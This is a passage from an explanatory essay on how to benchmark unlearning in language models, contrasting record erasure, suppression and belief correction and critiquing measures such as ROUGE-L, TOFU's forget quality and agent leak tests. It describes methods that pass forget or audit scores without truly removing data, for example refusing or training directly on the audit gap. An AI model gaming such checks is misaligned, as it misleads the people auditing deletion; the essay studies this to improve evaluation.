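For record erasure, the right reply depends on the retrained reference. The reference would usually repeat the claim if 900 false articles remained in its training data, and would usually give the true answer if only reports of good trials remained. In the table, a reply passes for erasure if the reference would usually give it, though a real test would compare probabilities over many replies.

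| Reply | Erasure, 900 false articles left | Erasure, only sound trials left | Suppression | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Gives the true answer | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Recommends the herb | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Repeats the old claim | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Repeating the claim is the best reply when the company has promised only to erase 100 articles, and the worst one for the patient.

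A word-overlap score makes the problem worse because it penalizes a correction for repeating words from the false claim. RWKU's version of ROUGE-L measures the share of the forbidden answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order, and lower scores are better. Suppose the forbidden answer is "The vitamin cures the disease". The true reply "The vitamin does not cure the disease" contains four of those five words, so it scores 80%, close to the 100% for the old claim. "Try ginger instead" gets the best possible score, zero, because it contains none of them.

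*CURaTE* (2026), which tests the unlearning of common misconceptions, partly addresses this problem. A model can move away from one wrong answer by giving another, so *CURaTE* measures how closely the reply resembles phrases such as "I don't know". A wrong answer like the herb then no longer counts as a success, but the true answer would also score low. *RESTOR* avoids both errors by scoring replies against the true facts.

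### How reliable the scores are

The choice of measure can change the result even when everyone agrees on the goal. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that TOFU's forget quality depends strongly on whether the tester uses the original answers or paraphrases. In multiple-choice tests, a model may favour option A regardless of its content. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that moving the correct answers to option D raised one method's unlearning score from 76 to a perfect 100, though the model was the same.

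*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgements on 360 questions and found poor agreement. A language model judge matched the human judgements much better, and using it changed the ranking of methods on RWKU.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) provides the most systematic check and is also the main attempt at a common suite. It brings 13 unlearning methods and 16 measures from TOFU, MUSE and WMDP into one program. It also tests the measures themselves on models whose training history is known. A faithful measure separates models that learned the target facts from models that never did. A robust measure should not show the knowledge returning after a harmless change such as compression. Nor should it show the knowledge returning faster under further training than a model that never had it would learn it.

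*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied the same approach to 13 measures for a model that answers questions about pictures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most faithful but less robust than the truth ratio. ROUGE-L came second overall, which seems to conflict with its poor agreement with human judgement. Both results can be right, because a measure that misjudges many single answers may still separate two groups of models on average. That might be good enough for a researcher ranking methods, but the woman needs a measure that correctly judges a single answer about one address.

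Even a perfectly faithful measure of this kind would give a corrected model a failing score because the model still knows the old claim. To test a measure of correction, researchers would need one group of models that believe the claim and another that know about it but reject it.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, show how much of a model's behaviour a single forget score can miss. They trained Qwen2.5 models to forget people from RWKU by rewarding certain kinds of reply, and all four rewards they compared lowered the forget score. A separate judge model then labelled replies to new questions. The table gives the median results over ten people for the model with 3 billion weights.

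| What earned the reward | Useful on the broader topic (%) | Leaked facts about the person (%) | Refused or avoided the person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out certain words | 60.0 | 32.5 | 73.3 |
| Leaving them out without refusing | 95.0 | 45.0 | 32.5 |
| A useful answer without the forbidden facts | 98.3 | 1.7 | 82.5 |
| Refusing | 6.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The labels can overlap, so a reply that steers from King to horror novels in general counts as both useful and avoiding the person. Even the best row would be inadequate for the patient, because he needs an answer about this particular vitamin. General remarks about nutrition would not help him decide whether to keep taking his drug.

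### Indirect questions and neighbouring facts

TOFU and MUSE mostly use direct questions, so they can miss knowledge that a model still uses in its reasoning. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote six kinds of question that require more than one step. For example, a model that has forgotten Louis Joseph's French citizenship might still work out on which continent he was a citizen. They tried six unlearning methods on three models and measured how much of the original accuracy disappeared:

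forget quality = 1 − accuracy after / accuracy before

On Llama 3.1 8B, one method removed 63.5% of the accuracy on questions that follow a simple chain of facts, but 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a denied consequence ("if A then B, but not B, so not A"). NPO removed 71.9% of the accuracy on direct questions and 26.8% on the backward ones. Some methods showed the reverse pattern. RMU removed 22% of the accuracy on direct questions and 87.9% on questions that combine several conditions, so indirect questions aren't always the harder test.

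Qian and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison, so a correct indirect answer doesn't necessarily mean that erasure failed. For belief correction, indirect questions are useful because they test whether the model draws new conclusions from the corrected belief. If the vitamin doesn't cure the disease, the model should conclude that a patient who takes only the vitamin still needs treatment. A formula that rewards lost accuracy doesn't measure whether the model reaches that conclusion.

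The opposite error is to forget too much. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark with 25 facts on each of four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the questions about it elicits it. Some questions name the topic and ask for the fact, some give the fact and ask for the topic, and some do neither. Other questions check for this error at 16 levels of distance from the topic, starting with the shuttle's earlier flights. A few share only a word with the topic, such as one that asks which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger".

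A small Llama model that had unlearned the topic with RMU, using an older set of training questions, still revealed 4% of the facts when asked directly. It revealed 80% once indirect questions were included, and all of them when the question gave the fact and asked for the topic. Its accuracy on the closest facts it should have kept fell from 44% to zero. With Peleg and colleagues' own training questions, the share of facts still recoverable after NPO dropped from 96% to 12%, while the share after RMU stayed at 100%. A poor score can therefore reflect poor training data as much as a poor method.

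SUITE's ideal is to remove the target fact and leave every neighbouring fact unchanged. That is right for the woman, because facts about her street and neighbours should stay in the model. But a correction has to spread to related claims, so a test that penalized every change outside the 1,000 vitamin articles would give a successful correction a lower score.

### Agents and proof of deletion

Many models now work as agents, which look things up and use other software before they answer. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in such an agent in *K-Bench*. They put made-up personal details in the model's weights, its prompt or a collection of documents it could search, then looked for them in six places: the written reasoning, the requests to other software, the results that came back, the retrieved documents, the final answer and a summary.

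In one case, a filter removed a man's date of birth from the answer, but the date still appeared in the result of a database search. When the details were in the prompt or the documents, tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE showed no leak, while the agent leaked them on 22% to 86% of queries. This comparison is slightly unfair, because TOFU and MUSE were designed to test weights, and no unlearning method would remove a database record, which needs ordinary deletion. But a leak of the woman's address matters to her whichever part of the product it comes from.

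Yu and colleagues also tried twenty published methods on details stored in a model's weights, and none demonstrably removed them. The best method changed with the underlying model, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another. They say TOFU credits any model that refuses to answer. That is true of tests that check only whether the answer is missing, but TOFU's forget quality compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, and a model can refuse while still assigning a much higher probability to the right one.

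A corrected model would need a different agent test, one that checks whether the agent orders the pills after a web search returns one of the old vitamin articles. The article can appear in the search results without harm if the agent doesn't act on it.

Some researchers want benchmarks to cover proof as well. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a company should be able to show a person that it dealt with her data. Their measure is the average drop in log-probability per token between the original model and the unlearned one:

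G = average of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

If G is clearly higher for deleted records than for retained ones, the company has evidence to show an auditor. None of the eleven methods tested did well on all four criteria: providing this evidence, forgetting, retaining knowledge, and not leaking which records had been deleted. NPO, for instance, failed only on retaining knowledge.

Their remedy raised most of the scores, but it also shows how a method can score well on a benchmark without erasing the record. It first trains the model directly on G, so the evidence appears whether or not the record's influence is gone. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts replies, and the system rejects any that depend too much on the deleted records. The company therefore still uses the weights trained on the woman's page, which makes this suppression under the definition of record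 erasure.

### The case for a single suite

A company has to honour all these requests in the same model. It might correct the vitamin claim in March and erase the woman's page in April, and the erasure could damage the correction. Separate benchmarks run on separate models would not detect that damage. Interference is a real risk, since Lee and colleagues found that four successive deletion requests made a model steadily less useful.

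Much of the testing would also be the same. Whatever the goal, the model should still write clearly, answer questions about unrelated subjects and keep the change after compression. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that usefulness, large requests and repeated requests matter for model editing too. Since rankings vary with the underlying model, a shared set of tests run on the same models would make results from different papers much easier to compare.

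A defender might go further and put every goal on one scale, by measuring how far a method moves the model from where it started to where it should be:

score = 1 − |m − m_target| / |m_original − m_target|

Here m is some measurement, such as how often the model endorses the vitamin claim. If that rate was 95% at first, is now 10%, and has a target of 2%, then 8 points of the original 93-point gap remain, and the model scores 1 − 8/93, or 91%. The target comes from the retrained reference for erasure and from the facts for correction.

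This score breaks down when erasure requires almost no change. If the company erases one vitamin article, the original figure might be 95.0% and the target 94.9%. A chance rise to 95.4% would then give a score of minus 400%. More importantly, the same score of 91% would describe how closely the company had reproduced a different training run when the task was erasure, but how close the model was to the truth when the task was correction.

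### Why a combined score would mislead

Averaging makes this worse. Suppose each of the four replies about the vitamin can earn one point for erasure, one for suppression and one for correction. With 900 false articles still in the data, the true answer earns two of the three points, while the refusal, the herb and the old claim earn one each. A harmless refusal therefore gets the same average as a dangerous false claim.

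TOFU addresses a similar problem in its separate score of general usefulness by combining nine measurements with a harmonic mean, which a single very low value pulls down sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give 0.08, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.71. This works because all nine measurements should be high, but it can't help when the reply that raises one score lowers another.

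The two goals also face different adversaries. If a suite averaged the membership test that matters to the woman with the vitamin debate that matters to the patient, a company could leak deletion requests and still score well overall because its model argues well.

Testing erasure also requires a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) observes that a company with such a model would not need unlearning. Testing correction requires someone who can establish the facts. A team with only one of these could run only half of a combined benchmark.

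### Shared tests with separate targets

Researchers could use the same questions for both goals, with a separate answer key for each. *OpenUnlearning* already provides much of the software, and *OFFSIDE*, which tests models on false football rumours, has separate questions for material to forget, material to keep and corrected facts. The table shows how the same tests could serve different goals.

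| Shared test | Record erasure | Concept removal | Belief correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and reworded questions | The retrained model's answers, about as often | No better than a model that never studied the topic | The true answer |
| Questions with several steps | The same as the retrained model | No better than that model | Conclusions that follow from the truth |
| Neighbouring facts | The same as the retrained model | Unchanged outside the concept | Changed only where they depended on the error |
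| Further training on related text | The record returns no faster than in the retrained model | The skill returns no faster than a new model learns it | The truth survives |
| Membership inference | The same result as on the retrained model | Not relevant | Not relevant |

Each paper would have to name its goal and its reference before reporting any results, much as Yoon and colleagues ask. It could then report several columns of results, but nobody would add them into a single score.

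A benchmark designer could use TOFU's invented authors to train all the reference models with little compute. The designer could teach a small model that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, then add 100 documents that say she writes romance, and give the unlearning method only ten of them. A reference model trained without those ten would probably still answer "romance", and so should the model after record erasure. A reference model trained without any of the 100 would answer "historical fiction". For other authors, the designer could leave out the true genre. After concept removal, the model should then only be able to guess the genre, while a correction method would receive the true genre and have to teach it. Follow-up questions, such as where a bookshop should shelve her novels, would test whether the correction had spread to related answers.

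The suite should also include a model that refuses every question about the target and one ruined by gradient ascent. If either gets a top score on some measure, that measure can't count as evidence on its own. The gradient ascent results in *MUSE* suggest that this check would catch real mistakes.

Such a suite would still leave a good deal out. Invented authors are isolated facts that a model learned recently, whereas a stereotype or a mistaken idea of what counts as a cure may affect thousands of answers. The suite would also need real claims, with dates and sources in their answer keys, because a new trial could change the right answer about the vitamin. The answer key for erasure would not need such updates, because a medical discovery cannot change what the model would have learned without the woman's page.
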